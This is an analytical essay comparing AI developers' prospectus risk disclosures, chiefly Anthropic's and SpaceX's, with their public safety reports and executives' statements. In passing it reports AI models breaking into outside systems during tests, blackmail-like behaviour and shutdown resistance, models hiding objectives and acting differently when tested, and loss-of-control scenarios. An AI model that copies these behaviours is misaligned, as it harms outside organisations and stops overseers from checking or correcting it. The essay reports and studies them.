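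These studies show that developers select self-serving evidence of capability, but give less support to the idea that developers use evidence of danger for the same purpose. None of the 15 most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data measures a dangerous ability or a model's misbehaviour. In the typical announcement of 2025, developers boasted about mathematics, science and programming, though the Mythos announcement was an exception.

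The distraction version has slightly better support. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. It records tests of social bias, a present harm, for three of them, and all three developers used the same measure, either alone or with one other. Thin testing of bias is consistent with companies paying more attention to future dangers, but they might also neglect bias for reasons unrelated to extinction.

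### Warnings and openness are different things

A company that wanted to earn trust could publish more about itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclosed where their training data came from and how much computing power they used. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The 2025 index changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but some companies had stopped publishing facts that they used to disclose.

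IBM scored highest, with 95. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36, while xAI and the image company Midjourney were last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The 2025 results of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* count against treating warnings as a sign of general openness. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored higher than Anthropic but says far less about human extinction. Anthropic didn't submit a transparency report, so the researchers gathered its information themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher. Anthropic still disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and more, and by 2025 it had risen to second among the six companies scored in all three editions. Its reputation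 for candour therefore has some basis compared with its closest rivals, though not compared with IBM.

### A fortnight in June

The accusation of marketing intensified in June 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026), within two weeks both companies published papers urging a global slowdown in frontier AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. They also offered developers free tools. Stan found the tension "hard to miss", since listed companies would face pressure to grow even faster.

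Some of the alarm may have come from reporters. News stories said that Anthropic had called for a pause before humanity lost control of AI, but Bode, a critic of the company, read the company's post and found it was mostly about AI software building other AI software. He blamed the coverage for giving Anthropic free marketing.

The timing proves little, because both companies release models every few months and warn about AI often, so most warnings will come close to a launch. The confidential filings were rarer, so a warning near one is harder to explain as coincidence. But publicity meant to stir up interest in the shares would have risked breaking gun-jumping rules, and lawyers usually advise a company to say less in the weeks around a filing.

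The companies' next actions are more informative. In September, both chief executives called for AI development to slow down (Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). OpenAI postponed its offering, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "ill-advised", while Anthropic went ahead (Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Delaying an offering costs far more than publishing a paper, although a company can also have financial reasons for a delay. Anthropic's decision to proceed doesn't prove that its warnings were insincere. Its leaders may believe that a careful developer needs money to stay at the frontier, which could be right even though it is convenient for them.

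### What employees have to gain

Many people inside these companies, including some with nothing to sell, express the same fears. That September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Researchers who spoke to Huo said the leading companies were too focused on racing each other while safety fell behind.

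Such statements are hard to explain as corporate advertising, because they accuse the employer of recklessness. Someone who resigns also gives up a salary and usually any unvested shares. Staff who stay have mixed incentives, since many own shares that would rise if investors came to see the technology as more powerful. Individuals can also gain attention and status from a frightening prediction, as Ng's newsletter and the Undark essay suggest.

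The resignations are good evidence that people who know the technology are really afraid of it, but they don't show how a company uses that fear. A marketing department can build a campaign around something its engineers sincerely believe, and their belief probably makes the job easier.

### Telling a warning from a promotion

A developer could make its warnings more credible by saying in advance which test results would alarm it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM and found that their practices varied considerably. It recommended that developers publish, before testing, examples of results that would indicate a substantial increase in risk. A company that had done this could not wait until it saw the scores to decide whether to market the model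 as safe or dangerous.

The dangers a company puts in its own headlines would also help show whether its warnings are marketing. A launch post that opened with a model's tendency to hide its mistakes would be hard to mistake for an advertisement. Keeping a model off the market after a rival had begun selling one with the same abilities would be hard to explain as marketing, because the company would be losing customers and getting little publicity in return. If a company dropped its warnings whenever a competitor had the more dangerous model, that would suggest the warnings were promotional.

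Private documents would be more revealing still. The marketing claim would be hard to reject for a company that listed the danger of its next model among the reasons to invest, while expressing only regret in public. The claim would look much weaker if the company gave investors the same warning and admitted that safety might delay the model or reduce its revenue. Outsiders rarely see these documents unless someone leaks them or a lawsuit makes them public.

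## Anthropic's prospectus compared with its other statements on risk

Anthropic's prospectus gives investors a milder account of some dangers than the company and its staff gave other people at about the same time, and a harsher account of others. In August 2026, Anthropic published a long report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, spoke publicly about human extinction. The prospectus followed on 26 October.

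### How long the risk section is

The risk factors take up about 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words. Mills compared that length with the risk sections of other technology companies' offerings. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words about its risks, and Meta, which went public in 2012 as Facebook, wrote 15,600.

These figures aren't good evidence that Anthropic was unusually frank, even though they make it look unusual. Quantinuum's risk section is more than three times as long as Meta's, though hardly anyone thinks a quantum computer might end civilisation. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

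The dangers of AI itself fill only part of the 69,800 words, and many of Anthropic's other warnings are quite ordinary. Ortutay mentions the loss of key staff, local opposition to data centres, and dependence on a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Anthropic admitted that it had underestimated its need for computing power and warned that it might now buy too much.

### What Anthropic says has already happened

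Anthropic's risk factors present some things as events that have happened and others as possibilities, and the verbs show which is which. The events are the better test of candour, because a company loses very little by warning of a possibility.

The most concrete incidents occurred during cybersecurity evaluations, when four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, according to Mills. One model found a password, logged in as an administrator, gathered more login details, changed the system's settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims of their own or were trying to avoid supervision. That is reassuring about the models' motives but less so about the company's test environments, which did not prevent models from breaking into outside systems while trying to finish their assignments.

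Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown. The best-known case, in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair, took place in a fictional scenario. It is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the break-ins, which affected real organisations.

The passages on weapons are more direct. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. The company added that its safeguards against misuse are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

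*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also disclosed, as Gadinis noted, that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test. The company was therefore telling investors that it relies more and more on models that are becoming harder for it to check.

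### What it says could happen

Anthropic's prospectus describes the largest harms as conditional. The sentence that made headlines begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and also attributes these concerns to regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

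Anthropic concedes elsewhere in the filing that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got past them. It also warns that its models' abilities may outpace its safety measures. A reader has to put these passages together with the condition about safeguards to see how worrying they are, because that condition alone might suggest that appropriate safeguards would deal with the problem.

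Several of the possible harms follow from the events. The models can conceal their behaviour, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". AI could also do more work on its own than human reviewers can monitor. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that a flaw in today's models could carry over and compound in successive versions, in ways that may be hard to detect or repair. Anthropic might also fail to notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred".

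Even if Anthropic's models did no harm, a serious accident with another developer's model could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that damaged the whole industry (quoted in Ortutay). Investors who buy shares in a careful developer are therefore only partly protected from the carelessness of others.

The warning about insurance best conveys the scale of the harm in business terms. Companies often caution that their policies may not cover every claim, but Anthropic cautioned that claims from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". The company could then go bankrupt and leave most victims uncompensated, though the risk factor is about the cost to the company.

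### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Reports focus on the harm its AI systems could cause. The company issues them under a voluntary framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which considers costs and benefits "from the perspective of the world at large". In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic set out to judge how far its systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and the protections in place.

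The second report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It focuses on three dangers: misaligned models that sabotage or tamper with an organisation from inside, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were not among them (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). The prospectus therefore describes some dangers that the safety report does not treat as a main category.

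Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests, according to a review on a technology blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also revealed an internal model, called Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than anything it sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release the model.

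Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had left its biological weapons filters off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models' answers. The lapse covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had overlooked these platforms and rated the risk "very low". In August the company revised that rating up to "low".

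In a second lapse on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could reach included Mythos Preview, again without the filters that block dangerous biology. In April, the same month it announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes.

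### The odds of extinction

Neither document seems to contain a probability of human extinction. Reporters would surely have led with such a figure if it were in the prospectus, and the numbers in their stories came from elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

In September, Hubinger spoke in support of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a public warning. He said "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

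The gap between these numbers and the "low" rating in the Risk Report does not show that anyone was dishonest, because a person can consistently believe that this year's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that there is a one-in-ten chance of one by 2036. The rating covers misalignment in the models that Anthropic had in July, and Hubinger said in the same statement that the risk from current models was low. His worry was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise later and might come from any developer.

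The rating is also vague. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and he would lean towards "medium" himself.

### Five subjects side by side

The table matches what Anthropic told investors with what it or its senior staff said elsewhere.

| Subject | Prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
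| Threat to humanity | Possible: "concerns have been raised". No probability reported | Amodei: 10% to 25%. Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade. Risk Report: loss of control over civilisation "at least plausible" if AI automates nearly all research |
| Break-ins during tests | Happened: four models entered outside systems | Happened: three incidents, in a set of 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access |
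| Hidden misbehaviour | Happened: models conceal objectives better. Possible: ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Risk Report: models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities; misalignment risk "low" |
| AI doing Anthropic's research | Happening: "large and growing share" of code. Possible: flaws pass to later models | Risk Report: AI cannot yet replace all research staff; best score 62.8% on an internal test, against a bar of 85% |
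| Biological safeguards | Happened: people got past safeguards. Possible: safeguards "may fail to operate as intended" | Risk Report: filters off for 133 million chats; February rating corrected from "very low" to "low" |

The internal test in the fourth row consists of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. A model passes if it finds the root cause. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

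### Applying the test for selective framing

Anthropic told both investors and the public that the break-ins had happened, so this isn't selective framing. The figures of four models and three incidents aren't directly comparable, and the company had ten more weeks to investigate before it filed the prospectus. In the safety discussion, though, Mowshowitz stresses a more damaging detail, that Anthropic hadn't noticed the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old test runs. An investor would want to know that too, because it bears on how much else the company might have missed.

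The prospectus gave a gloomier account of hidden misbehaviour than the Risk Report did. Much of the Risk Report's argument for a "low" rating rests on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against their developer without being caught. Anthropic admitted that it might be wrong about this; such abilities are by nature hard to see. In the prospectus, it emphasised instead that its models were getting better at concealment and that its measurements might get worse. The accounts differ because the Risk Report is meant to assess present models, while the prospectus's risk factors are meant to cover what could go wrong later.

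Anthropic's treatment of AI research is harder to judge. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the company's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. In the Risk Report, Anthropic listed the same process as one of the three main dangers. It described an extreme version in which progress feeds on itself until, within a year, it amounts to scaling AI up by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion.

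In its prospectus, Anthropic described AI that improves AI as a plan, and also warned investors about the hazard in the passages on inherited flaws and unnoticed acceleration. Elsewhere it has presented the same technology as a hazard. Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down is consistent with the plan. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

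The prospectus's wording on safeguards comes closer to selective framing. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "may fail to operate as intended", when it had known for at least ten weeks that it had left some of its biological safeguards off for eleven months. Item 105 doesn't stop a company from saying that a risk has already come true, and Anthropic did so in the same sentence when it wrote that people had circumvented its safeguards. The press accounts of the filing don't mention the contractor chats. If the filing doesn't either, this wording is a fair example of selective framing.

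In Anthropic's defence, its statement that the safeguards "are incomplete" is in the present tense and arguably covers a gap in them. The company had also disclosed the lapse publicly in its Risk Report. Still, investors who relied on the prospectus alone would have learned less about this failure than readers of that report.

Anthropic may also have described the same safeguards differently to the public and to investors. When it replied to Coxon in September, it pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and City AM put the words "strongest safeguards" in its headline. Weeks later, in October, the company told investors that its safeguards were incomplete. These statements are compatible, because the best safeguards in an industry can still be inadequate. But a member of the public who heard only the September statement would have been more reassured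 than an investor who read the October one.

### Who is worried about extinction

The threat to humanity is the most important subject in the table and the one where the wording differs most. Amodei's odds are a poor comparison for the prospectus because they are his personal opinion, may date from well before the filing, and cover all of AI. The Risk Report is a better comparison because Anthropic wrote it as a company, ten weeks before the filing.

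In that report, Anthropic said models that developed dangerous goals while automating research could cause unbounded harm, "up to and including humanity losing control over civilization entirely". The company had no consensus on how likely this was, but it stated as its own view ("we think") that impacts of that size are at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields. In the prospectus, it used the graver word "existential", but attributed the concern to unnamed people inside and outside the organisation.

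The people the prospectus describes as "within our organization" include the chief executive and the head of alignment science. The phrase is accurate, but it would also fit a company where only a few engineers were worried. An investor might well judge the warning differently knowing that the chief executive puts the odds at one in ten or higher.

The law explains why the prospectus gives no probability of extinction. Item 105 does not require one, and under Section 11 a company may have to defend whatever it puts in a registration statement, so few lawyers would let a client publish such a figure. The law explains less well why the prospectus does not use "we" when it describes this concern, because Anthropic was willing to write in the same filing that "our most capable models" had shown abilities useful to weapon makers. The company could have said that its leaders shared the concern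 without giving a probability.

In September, Semafor wondered how lawyers would handle this, calling "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor". In the sentence the lawyers eventually wrote, AI systems pose the risk, other people raise the concern, and Anthropic is mentioned only as the employer of some of those people.

A passage on misuse is similarly impersonal. Anthropic told investors that bad actors had already carried out high-profile cyberattacks "using AI's capabilities", a phrase that doesn't identify whose AI they used. In September it had published a detailed report on people misusing its own products, with samples of the malicious code and the instructions they had typed in. The company said these were "the most notable and novel" cases rather than typical ones, according to the Florida radio station WDBO. Investors could easily find that report, but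 the quoted sentence would not have led them to it.

### The founders' letter

In the prospectus, a letter from the founders to prospective shareholders also describes Anthropic as part of the answer to AI's dangers. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they write, adding that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. They say they founded the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay observes that Anthropic presents the share offering itself as a step towards reducing the risks.

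The company looks much less in control in the risk factors than in the founders' writing about avoiding dangers. The lawyers write that safeguards have failed to stop people, that models may progress faster than anyone can evaluate them, and that the need to stay at the frontier may conflict with safety. Mills sees the last of these as the central tension, since shareholders will press the company to build better models than its competitors.

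Some of this contrast is unsurprising. A founders' letter is optional and meant to persuade, whereas SEC staff often ask companies to remove reassuring language from their risk factors. Both are in the same document, so investors can compare them, and Section 11 applies to both. The letter doesn't count as selective framing in the sense used here, because it addresses the same audience as the risk factors.

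The letter is mild even compared with Amodei's own essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it. The sentence in the letter makes a much weaker claim, that a powerful tool can do harm. The same is true of electricity or chemistry, and few people would refuse to buy shares because of it.

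### Whether the filing was candid

Most reporters thought the filing was strikingly frank. Mills called it "an unusually candid warning", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the disclosures "unusually exhaustive". Mowshowitz, who read the filing two days after it appeared, thought it downplayed the danger "quite a lot". He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

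The reporters and Mowshowitz judged the prospectus by different standards. The reporters compared Anthropic with other companies selling shares, almost none of which has suggested that its product might threaten humanity. Mowshowitz compared the filing with Anthropic's other statements and with his own view of the danger, which is much darker than most people's. He had welcomed the August Risk Report, even though he disputed its ratings, because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed alarming things in it. People who see little danger can find the same warning overdone. The blogger Reece (2026), for example, responded "Yawn" to it and puts the risk to humanity at 0%.

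On extinction, the matched statements support Mowshowitz. The sentence quoted by ABC News takes up 61 words in a section of 69,800, uses the passive voice, and is vaguer about who holds the belief than either the Risk Report or Hubinger. He may be a little unfair about brevity, because the subject evidently came up more than once. Two headings in his own commentary are about people worrying that AI will kill everyone, and a third is about the business of "maybe killing everyone".

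The press interpretation is better supported on what the models have already done. The account of the stolen password and the admission about weapons are both specific and unflattering. Anthropic also gave investors a more worrying picture of concealment than its safety report did. Everyday engineering problems do not normally involve a product that hides its objectives from the people testing it.

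Some of what reporters called candour in the filing had already appeared in Anthropic's safety publications. Anthropic had described break-ins in August, and the blackmail result dated from May 2025. Including these facts in a registration statement still matters because it brings them under Section 11.

Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was understating its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the omission directly concerns shareholders, because Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos and kept Model 2 for internal use, and it could lose a great deal of revenue if it did the same with its next flagship. People usually suspect developers of hiding danger from investors to protect the share price, but a developer could also have a reason to hide how much money it would give up to avoid that danger.

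### The amended versions

Anthropic had chosen the phrase about existential risks well before the public filing. Reece quotes a Reuters story of 29 September reporting that the company planned to use it. The company had submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June. If the warning was added after that draft, the company's lawyers or the SEC's reviewers may have prompted it. It was more likely the company's own idea if the first draft already included it.

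The changes that people noticed in the prospectus after 26 October were financial. The first public version came out too soon after the end of September to include full third-quarter accounts, and Mowshowitz expected an amendment to add them. Sacra's *Anthropic* later cited the S-1 for third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, which suggests that an amendment did so. *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide for investors, reports that Anthropic announced a price range on 10 November and had increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares by the final prospectus of 19 November.

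Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 between the first public version of the prospectus and the last, but commentators do not seem to have reported any change to the risk factors between those versions.

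## What SpaceX, OpenAI and the listed technology companies tell investors

Other developers' filings help show whether securities law required Anthropic to warn of a threat to humanity or only allowed it to. SpaceX's filing is the best comparison, because the company went public under the same rules five months before Anthropic. OpenAI's filings are still private, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have published annual reports for years.

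We can compare what these companies tell investors on four points: whether they say that people could lose control of an AI system, whether they warn of misuse, whether they report past incidents as facts, and whether they connect any of these dangers with their own models. Anthropic does all four in its prospectus, though it attributes the gravest concern to other people.

### Grok's less restrained modes

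Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. It bought Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June after an offering that raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

Eleven days earlier, SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Grok's "Spicy" mode for making images and "Unhinged" mode for voice were meant to give users "greater flexibility and control". Gadinis quotes that phrase to contrast SpaceX with Anthropic, whose founders' letter describes giving up substantial revenue to hold back a model. He attributes the contrast partly to how the companies earn money. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it gains when people spend longer with Grok, and a less constrained chatbot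 is more engaging. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks and insurers, which pay for predictability.

That is a reasonable account of the two businesses, but it makes SpaceX's disclosure look worse than it was. The phrase comes from the risk factors, and SpaceX warned in the next sentence that the modes present "heightened risks" because they may be harsher than its standard products. Its examples included explicit content, deceptive output and sexual or exploitative images of people who had not consented. It added that the modes could attract lawsuits and drive away advertisers, and that new laws might force it to restrict or withdraw them. Someone who read the whole paragraph would have learned that SpaceX chose to sell a product it considered riskier than its ordinary one.

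PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* pairs the warning with Musk's remark in March that Grok's image tool allows whatever an R-rated film does. The two statements differ because Musk was telling users what the product permits, while Item 105 requires SpaceX to tell investors what might go wrong as a result. The case for selective framing would be stronger if Musk had also promised users that the tool could not produce illegal images.

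### What SpaceX reported as fact

SpaceX also told investors that third parties "have in the past used, and may in the future use" its AI for improper purposes. Its examples range from copyright infringement to cyberattacks and activities that threaten people's safety. The sentence covers both past and future, so a reader cannot tell which of these misuses have happened.

Most of that list is boilerplate. Meta's annual report for 2024 had a very similar one, but Meta wrote only that it could not guarantee that others would not misuse its models. The most informative part of SpaceX's list is therefore the claim that misuse had already occurred.

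SpaceX was more specific about sexual images. It disclosed that regulators and police in the US and abroad were investigating allegations that people had used its AI to make explicit images without consent, or content showing children in sexualised contexts. It also faced proposed class actions over the same allegations. Ireland's data protection regulator opened a large inquiry in February 2026 into how Grok's developer handled Europeans' personal data, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission was asking SpaceX and other companies how they had checked the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

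Satter, Wang and Dastin reported on 23 April that an earlier version of the prospectus already warned that SpaceX could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. In the June version, SpaceX noted in brackets that it had lost access to markets in the past. Zeff and Dave (2026) reported in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that the company had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could stem from complaints about Grok's images. That sum is harder to dismiss as lawyers' caution than a written warning, because it reduces reported profit.

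Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called the disclosures about Grok "unvarnished". That description is about right for the company's legal troubles, because an investor could learn from the disclosures who was investigating and what they suspected.

The business risk factors give less detail about Grok's other failures. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, and xAI publicly apologised. The risk factors do not describe this episode and mention only allegations that Grok is susceptible to "data poisoning", which means corrupting a model through the material it learns from. An advertiser deciding whether to return to X would probably care more about the Hitler posts than about data poisoning.

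SpaceX also qualified its statements about the past at the start of its risk factors, where it wrote that it mentions past events "by way of example only" and that its wording does not indicate whether any particular risk has already come true. A reader therefore cannot infer from the word "may" that something has not happened yet, so the verbs are a poorer guide to the facts than those in Anthropic's prospectus.

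### Superhuman AI without loss of control

In the business section of its prospectus, SpaceX predicted that AI systems "will likely surpass unaided human cognition" and described a shift from tools to autonomous agents. It expected these systems to converge on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can.

Yet none of the business risk factors warns that people might lose control of such systems. "AI deception" appears without explanation in a long list of problems, between sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its user) and consumer protection. A passage on computer security refers to unspecified "issues related to AI agents". In another risk factor, the danger to the company is the public's reaction, because a perception that AI is very disruptive to society could lead to government restrictions or unrest.

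In its prospectus, SpaceX presents existential risk as a reason to buy its shares. It argues that humanity should settle other planets because a disaster on Earth could otherwise wipe it out. SpaceX lists asteroid impacts, volcanic activity, solar fluctuations and global wars as threats, but not AI, which it calls "our greatest tool for innovation and navigation" in the move into space.

Musk has said something quite different elsewhere. In 2014 he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A year later he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. In September 2026, three months after SpaceX's offering, he backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

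The prospectus warns investors that SpaceX is highly dependent on Musk and that his public statements could affect the share price. It does not mention that he considers one of the company's three lines of business a possible threat to human survival, though this would have been a natural addition. However, the odds he gave for that threat, like Amodei's, are poorly suited to comparison with a prospectus under the test for selective framing, and he gave them two years before the filing.

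xAI's own safety policy is a better match. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI named two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For the second, it promised to keep Grok's rate of dishonesty below one half on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. That is a lenient standard, but it shows that the company had told the public that loss of control was something it had to manage. Ten months later, when xAI belonged to SpaceX, the subject was missing from the business risk factors.

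The two documents deal with the same danger but address different audiences, and nothing suggests that the company stopped believing in the danger between the two. SpaceX can argue that the type of document explains the omission, because a safety policy covers remote dangers so that engineers look for them, while a prospectus covers only those likely enough to matter to an investor. It did say that risks it currently considers immaterial might become important later.

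SpaceX could also point out that AI brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 17% of its revenue. The rest came from rockets and satellites, and the company had to describe their dangers too, such as debris falling on populated land.

Size is a weak excuse for the omission, though, because AI took 76% of SpaceX's capital spending in the same quarter. The company estimated the market for its products at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI, so investors who accepted those figures were mostly buying an AI company. The omission is plausibly selective framing, and it would clearly be so if internal documents showed that managers thought loss of control was likely enough to matter to shareholders.

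The omission also counts against the claim that developers talk about danger to advertise their products. Renée Jones, a former director of the SEC division that reviews prospectuses, told The Information that companies and their lawyers are usually very cautious about what they disclose before an offering. SpaceX was less restrained, and called itself the most ambitious "innovation engine on (and off) Earth" on the first page of its prospectus. If warning of a threat to humanity were an effective way to sell AI shares, a company this willing to promote itself might have done so.

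### Questions from outside investors

Before SpaceX published the prospectus, some people had asked it for more information. In May 2026, former OpenAI employees and several nonprofit groups sent investors a letter about xAI's "unpriced risks", according to Encode. They thought xAI's poor safety record could complicate the offering. One co-author was Guidelight AI Standards, a group founded by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser.

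JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks* quotes two of the letter's questions: whether SpaceX would keep competing at the frontier of AI, and whether it would adopt the safety practices its peers were converging on. SpaceX answered the first in its prospectus by saying it was training its next frontier models, including Grok-5. On the second, it offered little more in its risk factors than a statement that it devotes "significant resources" to developing and testing its AI and might still miss problems, which any developer could say regardless of how careful it is.

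A second complaint came four days after the listing. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, told the SEC that SpaceX had not mentioned that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March. SpaceX had also left out a post in which Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government reports that SOC thought the departures should have prompted SpaceX to check whether xAI, which the merger valued at $250 billion, had lost value.

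SpaceX told investors about "changes in personnel", but presented them as part of a plan to speed up its AI work. It said its AI business "may" experience leadership turnover, although most of the founders had already left. Musk had been blunter with his followers on X less than three months earlier. No rule stopped SpaceX from using similar words in the prospectus, so this case comes closer to meeting all four conditions for selective framing than anything SpaceX wrote about Grok's modes. However, the risk concerned the value of the business, and only indirectly the safety of its models.

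SOC is not a neutral observer. It owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors about the company's governance. Musk's post was also public, so professional investors probably knew about it.

### OpenAI before and after the donation warning

When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it told early investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It also said that it might never make a profit and was under no obligation to try. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

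Most risk factors describe ways a company might fail. OpenAI also warned investors that if it succeeded in building AGI, investment returns might matter little. The warning was about investors' money and did not say that the technology might kill anyone. OpenAI later published the wording on its website, where the public could read it too.

OpenAI's later dealings with investors were more conventional. Press reports about its $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 focused on finances. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, and expected revenue of $11.6 billion the next year. Investors could reclaim their money if the company did not change its structure within two years. The reports did not mention safety, but this is weak evidence that the documents given to investors left it out, because reporters look for revenue figures.

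In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. Delaware's attorney general, who could have opposed the change, obtained a condition that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This condition should matter to investors at least as much as the old advice about donations, because it is binding. If the directors decided that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell, shareholders could not complain that the directors had ignored the lost profit.

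OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in mid-2026. By 13 September it had ruled out an offering that year, and The National reported that OpenAI was putting safety first as concern grew over the pace of AI development. Altman called an offering "ill-advised", which is consistent with that explanation. As a private company, OpenAI can stop training a model for a month without having to defend the decision on an earnings call.

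Postponing the offering also means that OpenAI does not yet have to publish its risk factors or accept liability for them under Section 11, a delay that helps any company with bad news to disclose. The decision may have made OpenAI safer, but it left the public with less information about the company than it has about Anthropic or SpaceX.

While the draft is confidential, outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI warns of losing control of its models, or whether it uses "we" in any such warning. They also cannot compare the draft's account of past incidents with what OpenAI has told the public, or see whether it estimates for investors what safety delays might cost. If OpenAI abandons the offering, the draft may never become public.

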